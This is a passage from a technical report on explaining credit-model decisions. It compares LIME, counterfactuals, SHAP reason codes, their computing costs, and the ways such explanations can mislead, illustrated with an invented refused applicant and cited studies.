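Next, LIME gives more weight to the copies that are closer to the original. In this example, the weight halves with each altered input, so the applicant's own file has a weight of 1, a file with one change 1/2, a file with two changes 1/4 and the full reference file 1/8. This is one setting of Ribeiro and colleagues' formula.

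Finally, LIME fits a linear model that makes the weighted squared errors as small as possible. When there are many inputs, it first picks out a few and drops the rest, so that the explanation stays short. For the applicant, the result is:

predicted default rate = 1.1 + 8.9 (card use) + 10.9 (missed payments) + 1.9 (short history)

Each bracket is 1 if the file has the applicant's value and 0 if it has the reference applicant's. The ranking is the same as with SHAP, but the coefficients add up to 21.7 points, while the real gap between the two applicants is 19. The linear model predicts 22.8% for the applicant and 1.1% for the reference applicant, while the black-box model predicts 24% and 5%.

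The coefficients also depend on the weights, and there is no standard way to set them. If all eight files count equally, the coefficient for card use is 7.5. As the weight concentrates on the applicant's own file, the coefficient rises towards 12, the effect of changing card use alone. Lundberg and Lee showed that one set of weights makes the same procedure return the Shapley values. With three inputs, those weights require the linear model to match the 5% and the 24% exactly and count the six mixed files equally.

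LIME can report how well its linear model fits, usually as R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the linear model reproduces. R² is 0.94 for the invented applicant but only 0.082 for the textbook chapter's own example, a real Taiwanese cardholder with a 12.6% predicted probability of default. The chapter suggests treating anything below 0.3 as a warning. LIME still produced a list of six weighted rules for the cardholder, which would look as convincing in a report as a list from a model that fit well. Nair and colleagues also argue that LIME is unsuitable for explaining refusals when the refused applicant is far from the accepted one, because a line that fits near the first may not fit all the way to the second.

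LIME is more obviously useful for finding faults in a model. *Explainable AI in Credit Risk Management* (Hadji Misheva, Hirsa and colleagues, 2021) applied it to models trained on data from Lending Club, a US platform for loans between individuals. For one loan that a model expected the borrower to repay, LIME's main reasons included that the borrower had paid more than $13,550.68 in total and that no money had been recovered after a default. A lender learns both facts only after it has paid out the loan. The LIME output is therefore enough to show that the model's accuracy of over 99% is no guide to how well it would judge new applicants.

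### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's data, ideally the smallest one, that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000. A computer can search for such a change by trying altered versions of the data and penalising each one for how far its prediction is from the desired one and how far the data is from the original. The applicant does not need to know how the model works.

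For the invented applicant, matching the reference applicant's card use would lower the prediction to 12%, matching the credit history would lower it to 21%, and changing both would lower it to 11%. None of these changes is enough for approval. Removing the missed payments would lower it to exactly 10%, which is enough, so the counterfactual is "with no missed payments, you would have been approved". The old scorecard would have approved the applicant after a smaller improvement in card use and credit history, so this kind of advice holds only while the same model is in use.

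The search can also try values in between. Suppose that one missed payment and card use of 40% would also give 10%. The applicant could then reach 10% either by removing two missed payments or by removing one and cutting card use by 45 points. A common way to compare these routes is to divide the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between applicants, then add the results. If the typical variation is one missed payment and 30 points of card use, the first route has a length of 2 and the second 1 + 45/30 = 2.5, so the first is the explanation. If card use typically varies by 50 points, the second route has a length of 1.9 and becomes the explanation instead. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object to relying on such figures alone. They are right to object, because the spread of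 an input across a population does not show how hard it is for one person to change.

Some changes are impossible. The applicant can't go back and make the missed payments, so the counterfactual helps only if the record is wrong. Other changes have side effects. Barocas and colleagues point out that someone who raises their income by changing jobs resets their length of employment, which the model may also use.

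Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different counterfactuals for this reason. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that counterfactuals of one broad type always exist, and that there can be very many of them when inputs take many values. But counterfactuals can be of poor quality. The textbook chapter describes a program that had to produce three for a refused cardholder in Taiwan without changing age, sex, education or marital status. One of its suggestions was to raise the latest payment from 1,500 to 514,591, on a bill of 27,705. Another was a higher credit limit, which is up to the lender.

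Barocas and colleagues note that a counterfactual can be good advice and still omit facts that counted heavily against a person. The applicant's counterfactual covers only missed payments, although card use accounts for 7.67 of the 19 points. A US lender could not send it as the whole explanation, because it leaves out a principal reason.

### From attributions to stated reasons

A refusal notice gives reasons in words, so a lender that uses SHAP has to turn numbers into phrases. It starts by ranking the inputs that raised the applicant's risk. For the invented applicant, missed payments come first with 9.67 points, followed by card use with 7.67 and the short history with 1.67. The ranking leaves out the sizes, so a narrow lead looks the same as a wide one, and it leaves out anything in the applicant's favour. Sudjianto and Burakov describe a simulated applicant whose late payments contributed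 1.87 to a gap of only 1.76, because other parts of the record, which the notice would not mention, partly offset them.

Real models often have several inputs that measure nearly the same thing, and ranking them one by one can fill a notice with repetition. Nair and colleagues demonstrated this on simulated credit card data, using a neural network with ten inputs. One applicant had an 86% probability of default, compared with 1.6% for the reference applicant. The table shows what share of the gap in log odds came from each input, and from each group of related inputs:

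| Group | Inputs taken separately | Group taken as one input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late payments | Accounts 30 days late: 31.3%; amount past due: 28.9%; accounts 60 days late: 16.6% | 75.7% |
| Age of credit history | 26.5% | 30.2% |
| Balances | Average card balance: 0.5%; total debt: −3.4% | −5.5% |
| Share of limits used | All open accounts: 0.0%; cards: −0.4% | −0.3% |

Without grouping, three of the top four reasons would be about late payments. Grouping can also change the order of the reasons. For one refused cardholder in the textbook chapter, the second most recent month's payment status had the largest single attribution, 0.571. The attributions for three older months added up to 0.693, so "pattern of late payments" replaced "recent payment delinquency" as the first reason.

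The chapter gets its group figures by adding up the members' attributions. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that this generally gives a different result from treating the group as one input, as Nair and colleagues do. If the lender grouped card use with credit history, adding the attributions would give 9.33 points, while treating them as one input would give (5 + 13)/2 = 9. The difference is small here, but it could decide a close ranking. Both methods lose detail, because an attribution for "card borrowing" does not show whether the problem was a high balance, which the applicant can pay off, or a low limit.

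The lender then looks up each group in a table of standard phrases, known as reason codes. According to the textbook chapter, most US lenders have between 40 and 80 of them. The applicant's figure of 85% becomes "share of card limits used", and the phrase may also omit whether the factor raised or lowered the estimated risk. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, an applicant whose oldest account was more than 24 years old had a positive attribution for age of credit history, meaning that it raised the estimated risk. They had deliberately built this odd pattern into the data. A notice that gave "length of credit history" as a reason would name the right factor, but almost anyone would think it meant the history was too short. Nair and colleagues would avoid this by requiring that a longer history never raise the model's estimate of risk.

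A reason code can also make an unlawful input sound harmless. The textbook chapter's sample table translates sex, marital status and education into "household composition on file". US law bars lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, so the lender should remove those inputs from the model instead of relabeling them.

Last, the lender decides how many reasons to give. Missed payments and card use make up 91% of the applicant's gap, so the lender could reasonably stop at two, but the applicant would not learn that the short history counted. With more inputs, stopping at two can leave out an important factor. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, imagine an applicant whose short history and heavy card use add 4 to the log odds, but only in combination. Late payments independently add 3, and recent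 credit enquiries independently add 2.5. The Shapley formula splits the 4 equally between short history and card use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But correcting the card use alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. The notice would give the applicant no reason to check the card figure, even if it was wrong.

Shanklin and colleagues show that ranking each factor by what would happen if it alone changed can also fail. Suppose a model applies the same penalty whether an applicant has one or both of two problems. For an applicant with both, fixing just one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors would score zero and neither would appear in the notice. Regulation B requires the principal reasons but does not specify how to divide a joint effect between them, so it does not settle which ranking to use.

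## What post-hoc explanations cost to compute

Explaining the invented applicant's refusal took eight runs of the model, because there are eight ways to mix three inputs from two people's files. Each further input doubles the number of combinations, so a model with 20 inputs has 1,048,576 and one with 30 has about 1.07 billion. If the lender uses 100 reference applicants instead of one, these numbers are 100 times larger. This is why SHAP has a reputation for being slow and computationally intensive, but how much it deserves that reputation depends mostly on the type of model.

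### Why there is no general shortcut

A computer can find exact Shapley values for some models without going through every combination, but for others the problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in a class of counting problems called #P. Suppose a model approves or refuses people based on 30 yes-or-no facts. Checking whether it refuses one combination is quick, but counting how many of the 1.07 billion combinations it refuses is a #P problem. Nobody knows how to solve a #P-hard problem in a time that grows only with, say, the square or cube of the number of inputs.

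An applicant's Shapley values add up to the gap between the model's prediction for that applicant and its average prediction, so subtracting their sum from the applicant's prediction gives the average. If the model outputs 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, multiplying the average by the number of possible input combinations gives the number of combinations the model refuses. A fast way to compute exact Shapley values would therefore also be a fast way to count refusals. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that the reverse also holds when the inputs are independent, so Shapley values are easy to compute whenever the average prediction is.

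The average is easy to compute for linear regression, where it equals the prediction for someone with average inputs, and for a decision tree, where it is the sum of each group's output times the chance of landing in that group. It is also easy for logistic regression if the lender explains the log odds, but not if the lender explains probabilities, because the conversion from log odds to probabilities follows a curve. For example, two applicants with log odds of −4 and 0 have default probabilities of 1.8% and 50%, which average 25.9%, but their average log odds of −2 correspond to a probability of only 11.9%. Van den Broeck and colleagues found that this curve makes the problem #P-hard for logistic regression with probability output and for neural networks built from the same curve.

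These results describe the worst case, and a real scorecard can be much easier. The invented scorecard has at most 17 possible totals, from 14 to 30 points. A computer can work out how likely each total is by adding one row at a time, without listing every combination.

Neural networks rarely have such a structure. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves that the problem is #P-hard even for a network with one hidden layer and binary inputs. According to *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025), using a single reference applicant does not help in general either.

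Marzouk and colleagues show that computing Shapley values for boosted trees takes polynomial time if the lender wants to explain the numerical score, but is hard if the lender wants to explain the final label, such as "approve" or "refuse". The score is the sum of the trees' outputs, so a computer can handle each tree separately, whereas the label depends on whether the whole sum crosses a threshold. Computing Shapley values is also hard, even for a single tree, when the lender fills in missing inputs only from people in a real data set who resemble the applicant.

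### Sampling with KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP is the usual method for models that have no shortcut for computing Shapley values. It follows LIME's procedure but uses the weights that produce Shapley values. It evaluates only a sample of the feature combinations, so its results are estimates.

According to the documentation of the SHAP package for Python, the default sample size is 2,048 plus twice the number of inputs. For a model with 30 inputs, that is 2,108 combinations, or about 0.0002% of the total. The cost with 100 reference applicants is:

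- **One applicant:** 2,108 × 100 = 210,800 model evaluations
- **A million applicants:** 210.8 billion evaluations
- **Time at a million evaluations a second:** 210,800 seconds, or about 59 hours

A lender can cut this computing time to 35 minutes by using a single reference applicant. LIME with 5,000 altered copies per applicant would take 83 minutes, although it measures something slightly different. If the lender combines 30 related inputs into eight groups, as it might for the reasons in a refusal letter, there are only 256 combinations. Running them all with 100 reference applicants takes about seven hours and avoids error from sampling combinations. The R package kernelshap calculates exact values by default for up to eight inputs, and mixes exact calculation with sampling beyond that.

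A simpler kind of sampling, which switches the inputs in a random order, shows how large the error can be. Averaged over all six orders, missed payments contribute 2 percentage points more than card use to the invented applicant's result, although card use contributes more in three of them. Averaging ten random orders would rank card use above missed payments about one time in six, and averaging 100 would do so about one time in 300. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many model runs.

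The choice of reference applicants is a second source of error. In a pilot experiment with neural networks, Yuan and colleagues (2022) found that individual attributions and the overall ranking of inputs fluctuated when the reference sample was small. Running more combinations does not reduce this error. If the attribution for card use typically varies by 5 points from one reference applicant to another, averaging over 100 of them leaves a typical error of 0.5 points.

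KernelSHAP's default settings can also hide small effects. Since version 0.47.0, the package has selected only ten inputs for each explanation and given the rest an attribution of zero, so in a model with 30 inputs, at least 20 get zero even if they affected the result. This may not matter for a letter that lists four reasons, but it could mislead a validator who wants to know whether the model uses a particular input at all.

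### How tree methods avoid listing combinations

Boosted trees allow an exact calculation because each part of the model depends on only a few inputs. In a tree three splits deep, at most three inputs determine whether a borrower reaches a given leaf (a final group), so in a model with 30 inputs, the other 27 receive no share of that leaf's output. A model with 500 such trees has at most 4,000 leaves, so comparing two people takes at most 4,000 small calculations instead of a billion runs of the model.

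Nadel and Wettenstein give a short formula for each leaf. Suppose a leaf's output is *w*, and a mixed file reaches it only when *a* particular inputs come from the applicant and *b* others come from the reference applicant. If *C* is the number of ways to choose *a* items from *a* + *b*, then:

- each of the *a* inputs gets *w* / (*a* × *C*)
- each of the *b* inputs gets −*w* / (*b* × *C*)

For example, one of the trees discussed earlier adds 0.05 to the log odds of heavy card users who missed payments. If the reference applicant is not a heavy card user and missed no payments, a mixed file reaches the 0.05 leaf only when both facts come from the refused applicant. So *a* is 2, *b* is 0 and *C* is 1, and each fact gets 0.025.

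TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and others published in 2020, was the first fast method of this kind. When it uses reference data, it compares every applicant with every reference applicant, so *n* applicants and *m* reference applicants require *n* × *m* comparisons. A million applicants and 100,000 reference applicants require 100 billion comparisons.

Most of these comparisons repeat each other. For the leaf in the example, all that matters about a reference applicant is whether they are a heavy card user and whether they missed payments. Suppose there are 1,000 reference applicants with the same mix of borrowers as the invented training data:

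| Reference applicants | Number | Card use gets | Missed payments get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither heavy user nor missed payments | 620 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Heavy user only | 180 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Missed payments only | 80 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Both | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | 1,000 | **0.0195** | **0.0245** |

The lender needs four calculations instead of 1,000. It sorts the reference applicants into groups once, then looks up the right average for each new applicant, so the work grows with *n* + *m*. Nadel and Wettenstein credit this improvement to PLTreeSHAP, a 2023 method by Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci. Nadel and Wettenstein's own method, WOODELF, uses the same idea but requires less work per applicant.

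The faster version of TreeSHAP, which uses training counts, reversed this tree's two attributions compared with the table, and its answer changed with the order of the splits. The calculation in the table uses reference data and does not depend on that order, which is a good reason to accept the slower computation.

### Running times on real data

Nadel and Wettenstein timed the methods on two large public data sets. For fraud detection, they explained 118,108 transactions with 397 inputs each, using 472,432 reference transactions. (Their paper reverses these two transaction counts, but only this order fits their estimates.) For network intrusion, they explained about 3.0 million records with 127 inputs each, using 4.9 million reference records. Each model had 100 trees, up to six splits deep. Most were XGBoost models, but PLTreeSHAP needed a similar model from another package, LightGBM.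 The tests ran on Google Colab with 50 GB of memory, and the graphics processor (GPU) was an A100.

| Method | Fraud data | Network intrusion data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP package, ordinary processor | 10 days (estimate) | 8 years (estimate) |
| SHAP package, GPU | 14 hours (estimate) | 3 months (estimate) |
| PLTreeSHAP, ordinary processor | 245 seconds | 44 minutes |
| WOODELF, ordinary processor | 12 seconds | 162 seconds |
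| WOODELF, GPU | 10 seconds | 16 seconds |

The ten-day figure for the first result is an estimate. Nadel and Wettenstein ran the SHAP package with 100 reference transactions, which took 177 seconds, and scaled up the time. This is reasonable because smaller tests confirmed that the time grows in proportion to the number of reference transactions.

However, a lender may need far fewer than 472,432 reference rows. The SHAP documentation for trees recommends 100 to 1,000. The documentation of Alibi, another explanation package, says that a couple of hundred can be accurate enough if they represent the population well. With 100 rows, the SHAP package took an average of only 1.5 milliseconds per transaction. WOODELF's main practical benefit is that a lender can use all its reference data, so its explanations don't depend on which rows it happened to sample.

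Lenders that use the SHAP package may have a smaller sample than they think. Nadel and Wettenstein report that its tree method supports at most 100 reference rows and ignores the rest without warning. The SHAP documentation for the package's separate tool for handling reference data describes 100 as a default that the user can raise. But in May 2024 a GitHub user complained that the tree method used 100 rows regardless of the setting. A lender that intends to use 1,000 reference applicants would need to check how many the software used.

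Deeper trees take longer to explain, even with the new methods. Each split on the way to a leaf has three possible cases: the applicant and the reference applicant both go towards the leaf, only the applicant does, or only the reference applicant does. If neither does, no mixture of their files can reach the leaf, so that case is left out. Three splits therefore have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, six have 729 and twelve have 531,441. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) uses a pattern in these combinations to reduce the work to a power of two, such as 4,096 for twelve splits, multiplied by a factor that grows much more slowly with depth.

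They tested it on the same fraud data with LightGBM models of 100 trees, again with 50 GB of memory but with a less powerful GPU, a T4:

| Method | Depth 6 | Depth 12 | Depth 15 | Depth 21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP package (all estimates) | 33 days | 97 days | 134 days | 209 days |
| PLTreeSHAP | 186 seconds | 3.8 hours | 12.8 hours (estimate) | Out of memory |
| WOODELF | 12 seconds | 58 minutes | 36 hours (estimate) | Out of memory |
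| WOODELF-HD | 14 seconds | 104 seconds | 285 seconds | 3 hours |
| WOODELF-HD, GPU | 18 seconds | 99 seconds | 171 seconds | 12 minutes |

The SHAP package would take an estimated 33 days at depth 6 in this test, compared with 10 days in the earlier one. The two tests used different models, and the researchers extrapolated the 33-day figure from only ten reference rows, so these estimates are rough orders of magnitude.

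At XGBoost's default maximum depth of six, the original WOODELF is slightly faster than its successor. But LightGBM has no depth limit by default, and Wettenstein and colleagues cite a study of 38 data sets in which the best maximum depth for XGBoost was around 13. A lender that tunes its model only for accuracy could end up with trees too deep for the older methods to explain efficiently.

### Quadrature methods

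Two methods from 2026 get rid of the combinations in a different way. Suppose each of the other inputs comes from the applicant's file with probability *p*, and otherwise from the reference applicant's. Card use adds 4 percentage points to the invented applicant's predicted default rate by itself, another 6 if the missed payments also come from the applicant's file, and another 2 if both other inputs do. On average, it therefore adds 4 + 6*p* + 2*p*² percentage points.

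The Shapley value is the average of this expression as *p* goes from 0 to 1, which is 4 + 3 + 0.67 = 7.67, the same as before. A standard technique called Gauss–Legendre quadrature can find this average from two values of *p*. The expression equals 5.36 at *p* = 0.211 and 9.98 at *p* = 0.789, which average 7.67. In general, half as many values of *p* as inputs, rounded up, are enough for an exact answer. This saves time only if a computer can evaluate the expression without listing the combinations. It can for trees, because each leaf's contribution is a product with one factor per input.

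Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, use eight points for every tree and find that more make no practical difference, even for very deep trees. On 12 models, their method ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as XGBoost's existing TreeSHAP code on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84. For a model of 1,000 trees up to 16 splits deep, explaining predictions for 1,000 people took 1.3 seconds instead of 7.8. The new method was also more accurate for trees deeper than 32 splits, where rounding errors build up in the old one. The developers have merged the code for ordinary processors into XGBoost for the release after version 3.2.0, so many lenders could get the improvement through a routine update.

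However, the improvement applies only to the version of TreeSHAP that uses training counts. *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021), an older improvement to the same version, is two to three times as fast as the original. It does part of the work once, in advance, which suits a lender that applies the same model to new data every month.

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026), the other new method, covers more kinds of model and lets the user choose the acceptable error. It calculates beforehand how many points will keep every attribution within that limit. In a medical-style survival model with 396,065 inputs, an exact explanation took about five minutes on a GPU. Allowing an error of one millionth cut this to 0.36 seconds. The guarantee does not cover rounding errors or the error from using too few reference applicants.

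QuadraSHAP also works for logistic regression if the lender explains the odds of default, because the odds are a product of one factor per input. The log odds are a sum of one term per input. For the same model, Shapley values are trivial to compute for the log odds, manageable for the odds and #P-hard for the probability. The SHAP package explains the log odds of XGBoost models by default, and can explain probabilities only if the user supplies reference data.

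### Storage, upgrades and validation

Storing the results takes very little space. Thirty attributions at four bytes each take 120 bytes per applicant, or 120 megabytes for a million applicants. But to reproduce an old explanation, the lender must also keep the exact model, the reference data, the software version and the settings, including the random seed if the explanation method used sampling.

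Software upgrades can create work even when the credit model stays the same. KernelSHAP's switch to ten inputs in version 0.47.0 could change a lender's attributions for identical data. Version 0.45.0 changed the layout of results for some models, which could break the programs that turn attributions into reasons for a letter. Someone has to test each upgrade and decide whether any changes matter.

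Validation multiplies the computing time. To measure how much KernelSHAP's results vary, a validator might repeat the calculation with ten different random samples, which would increase the time for a million applicants from 59 hours to 590. Doing all ten runs on only 10,000 applicants would take less than six hours and would probably reveal the same problems. Exact tree methods don't need repeated sampling of feature combinations, but the validator should still try different sets of reference applicants.

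### One refusal or a whole portfolio

A lender that explains one refusal has plenty of time. US law allows 30 days from a complete application, and even a loan officer who wants the reasons on screen can wait a second. Explaining every borrower in a portfolio is a much bigger job. The table compares three cases, each with 100 reference applicants on one machine:

| Model and method | One applicant | A million applicants |
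| --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees, SHAP package's tree method | 1.5 milliseconds | 25 minutes |
| Model with 30 inputs and a million evaluations a second, KernelSHAP | 0.2 seconds | 59 hours |
| Model with 30 inputs and 1,000 evaluations a second, KernelSHAP | 3.5 minutes | 6.7 years |

The first row scales up the timing on the fraud data, which averaged 1.5 milliseconds over a large batch. A single request would also need some start-up time. The other two rows use an assumed model speed.

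The last row could apply to a tabular foundation model, a large neural network trained in advance on many tables. For each prediction, it uses a lender's past loans as input along with the new application, which can take far more computation than running 500 small trees. KernelSHAP needs 210,800 of these predictions for one applicant.

A slow calculation may still be cheap, and a lender can shorten it by dividing the applicants among many machines. If a machine costs $1 an hour, the 59-hour job costs $59, whether one machine runs it for 59 hours or 59 machines finish it in one. The 6.7-year job costs about $58,600 at that rate, but a machine suited to a large neural network would probably cost more than $1 an hour.

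A lender that only wants to know how its model behaves overall can explain the model's predictions for a random sample of borrowers. Explaining 10,000 borrowers' predictions with KernelSHAP takes 35 minutes at a million model evaluations a second, but 24 days at 1,000 a second.

Post-hoc explanations are no longer slow or computationally demanding for boosted trees of ordinary depth, provided the lender explains the log odds. They never were for linear models or for scorecards explained in points. Computing exact Shapley values for neural networks with many inputs is infeasible in general. Sampled values are practical for a small, fast network, but they still require a lot of computation for large models such as tabular foundation models, especially when a lender needs an explanation for every borrower.

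## How post-hoc explanations mislead, and how to test them

The lender's explanation put missed payments first, with 9.67 of the 19 percentage points, and card use second, with 7.67. It compared the applicant with someone who had never missed a payment. Now suppose that the reference applicant has missed one payment, and still has 20% card use and ten years of credit history. This changes only the four predictions that take missed payments from the reference file:

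| Facts taken from the refused applicant | Reference applicant with no missed payments | Reference applicant with one missed payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 8% |
| Card use | 9% | 17% |
| Short history | 6% | 9% |
| Card use and short history | 10% | 19% |

The Shapley values are now 10.33 for card use, 3.83 for missed payments and 1.83 for the short history. The main reason for the refusal has changed, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both sets of numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and an applicant who receives only one set can't tell that the other exists.

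### The effect of the reference data

If the lender uses many reference applicants, the explanation averages the answers from each comparison. When 20% of the reference applicants have one missed payment and the rest have none, missed payments account for 8.50 points and card use for 8.20. At 30%, missed payments account for 7.92 points and card use for 8.47. The order switches at about 24%. A mild recession could push the share past that level and change the main reason given for refusing the same person with the same model.

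*On Machine Learning models explainability in the banking sector* (García-Céspedes, Alias-Carrascosa and Moreno, 2025) reports that, in a real credit risk database, the SHAP explanation for a client could change considerably depending on the other clients in the portfolio. A client's explanation may therefore change over time even if nothing in their record does, and two banks that use the same commercial model may give the same person different explanations. The researchers consider this a serious problem because customers and regulators expect an explanation to stay the same if the client has not changed.

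Every explanation of a refusal involves a comparison. The points that the applicant lost on the old scorecard also depended on what the applicant was compared with, and US rules accept more than one comparison. This is a good reason to accept the calculation, but it doesn't justify leaving the comparison out of the letter. A lender can largely fix the problem by choosing one set of reference applicants, keeping it until the model changes, and describing it in the explanation.

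### Correlated inputs

Many inputs in a credit file are correlated, and SHAP has no entirely satisfactory way to handle this. The lender can fill in missing inputs from reference files that resemble the applicant's or from all the reference files, and each option causes its own problems. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call this choice a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

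If the lender uses only similar files, a redundant input can change the whole explanation. Suppose the reference applicant has the same short history as the refused applicant, so that card use and missed payments have to explain a rise from 6% to 24%. Card use gets 8 points and missed payments get 10. The lender then adds a second credit bureau's figure for card use, which always matches the first. Knowing either figure now reveals the other, and the attributions become:

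| Input | One card-use figure | Two identical figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payments | 10 | 11.33 |
| Card use, first bureau | 8 | 3.33 |
| Card use, second bureau | – | 3.33 |

The predictions have not changed, but missed payments now get 1.33 more points, and the two card-use figures together get fewer points than the single figure did before. In a model with 40 inputs, splitting a factor like this could remove it from the four reasons given in a refusal letter.

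If the lender uses all the files, it has to run the model on people who could not exist, such as someone with 85% card use at one bureau and 20% at the other. The training data had no such cases, so the model's predictions for them may be close to arbitrary, yet they still affect the attributions. Suppose one version of the model uses only the first bureau's figure and another uses only the second's. They make identical predictions for every real applicant, but the explanation assigns all 8 points to a different input in each version. The difference hardly matters when both inputs lead to the same phrase in the letter, but it matters more when, as in a case Kumar and colleagues raise, one input is a sensitive characteristic and the other is a perfect stand-in for it. Two fairness audits of what is effectively the same model could then reach different results.

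One proposed fix is to use causal knowledge. If a low income leads to high card use, for example, the lender could credit income with their shared effect. Kumar and colleagues object that the attributions then depend heavily on how much the lender knows or assumes about causes. Another fix is to attribute the result to groups of related inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual inputs can fail for very simple functions with only one group of correlated inputs, and that grouped attributions can succeed. In the example above, treating the two card-use figures as one input restores the original 8 points.

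The problem may also be smaller in practice than these examples suggest. García-Céspedes and colleagues compared SHAP calculated from reference data with the faster version that uses training counts, and got very similar results even with correlated inputs. This suggests the choice between the two versions may matter little, but the result comes from one database and doesn't show that either version sensibly divides a prediction among correlated inputs.

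### Similar applicants with different explanations

Two applicants with nearly identical records and predictions should get nearly identical explanations. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) measures this by dividing the change in an explanation by the change in the inputs. Suppose that lowering the applicant's card use from 85% to 84% left the prediction at 24% but swapped the attributions for card use and missed payments. Each attribution would move by 2 percentage points, so the explanation as a whole would move by √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 points, or 0.0283. Dividing that by the 0.01 change in card use gives a ratio of 2.83.

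The researchers trained random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, on several public data sets. For each sampled case, they searched for the small change that altered the explanation the most. Both LIME and SHAP sometimes gave considerably different explanations for very similar cases. In a simple demonstration with two inputs, both methods were stable for a linear model but not for a neural network.

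Because the search looked for the worst case, these results show how far an explanation can move, but not how often it would move that far for real applicants. There is no agreed ratio above which an explanation is too unstable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add that the model itself may be unstable, and then it is less clear that the explanation should be stable. The predictions of boosted trees change in steps, so if many trees split at 84.5% card use, a faithful explanation should change there as well, and a smoother one would hide a fault that the validator needs to see.

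### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted against the applicant in one explanation and in their favour in another.

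The interviewees mostly ignored the exact numbers, since LIME and SHAP use different scales, and compared the top inputs, their order and the direction of their effects. Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into measures. "Feature agreement" is the share of the top inputs that two explanations have in common, and "rank agreement" is the share that also have the same position. The two SHAP explanations of the invented refusal have the same top two inputs in the opposite order, so their feature agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is 0.

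The researchers then compared six methods on several data sets, including the German Credit data, which has 1,000 loan applicants and 20 inputs. The methods disagreed more there than on criminal justice data with seven inputs, perhaps because 20 inputs can be ranked in many more ways. They also disagreed at least as much on a neural network as on logistic regression. In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

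LIME and SHAP measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, likewise found that reasonable descriptions of a credit model may disagree. "The most important factor" has no single meaning for a complex model, but lenders still have to name the important factors in a refusal letter. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree, with an adjustable target for how much. This would give lenders fewer conflicting answers, but methods that agree can still both leave out an important factor.

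Explanations can also differ because the models do. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated 10,000 artificial credit scores from a known formula:

score = 850 + 2.5 × (length of history) − 15 × (credit enquiries) − 4 × (late payments) − 100 × (share of limits used)

Li trained five kinds of model on these scores, all with low error, and computed SHAP values for each. The table shows the average size of each input's attribution, in score points:

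| Model | Enquiries | History | Card use | Late payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True formula | 37.5 | 31.3 | 25.0 | 24.0 |
| Random forest | 35.8 | 29.6 | 24.0 | 22.4 |
| Support vector machine | 35.6 | 27.7 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 36.5 | 30.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 |
| Convolutional network | 37.8 | 35.4 | 22.6 | 25.4 |
| Recurrent network | 41.8 | 31.4 | 23.7 | 22.1 |

Li concludes that no single explanation can be relied on, but the table supports a milder conclusion. All five models rank enquiries first and history second. The order changes just for card use and late payments, which are only one point apart in the true formula. Li also judges an explanation by how closely it matches the true pattern in the data, but a refusal notice has to describe the lender's model, so SHAP may have been right about all five models even where they differ. Even so, an applicant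 refused by two lenders with equally accurate models could get two different lists of reasons, both correct.

### Why an attribution cannot predict the effect of a change

A positive attribution for card use doesn't show that using less of the card limit would lower an applicant's predicted risk, though people often read it that way. This is true even in a model with only one input. Suppose the model predicts a 24% chance of default for the applicant and an average of 14% for the reference applicants. The attributions have to add up to the difference, so card use gets 10 percentage points. As card use goes from 80% to 90%, the predicted risk might rise from 22% to 26%, or it might fall from 26% to 22%. If the reference average is still 14%, the attribution is 10 points in both cases. In the second case, paying off a small part of the balance would raise the predicted risk.

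In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result. It covers every attribution method, including SHAP, that has two properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference average, and when the model is a sum of one function per input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function.

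Suppose someone uses attributions to judge whether a model's output rises or falls as an input increases near the applicant's value. The sensitivity is the chance of recognising a rising output, and the specificity is the chance of recognising a falling one, each taken for the model on which the method does worst. The theorem is:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each. The proof takes two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant and adjusts each one far from the applicant, among the reference data, until their attributions match. This adjustment requires a flexible model, such as a neural network. It does not work for linear models, where attributions show the correct direction.

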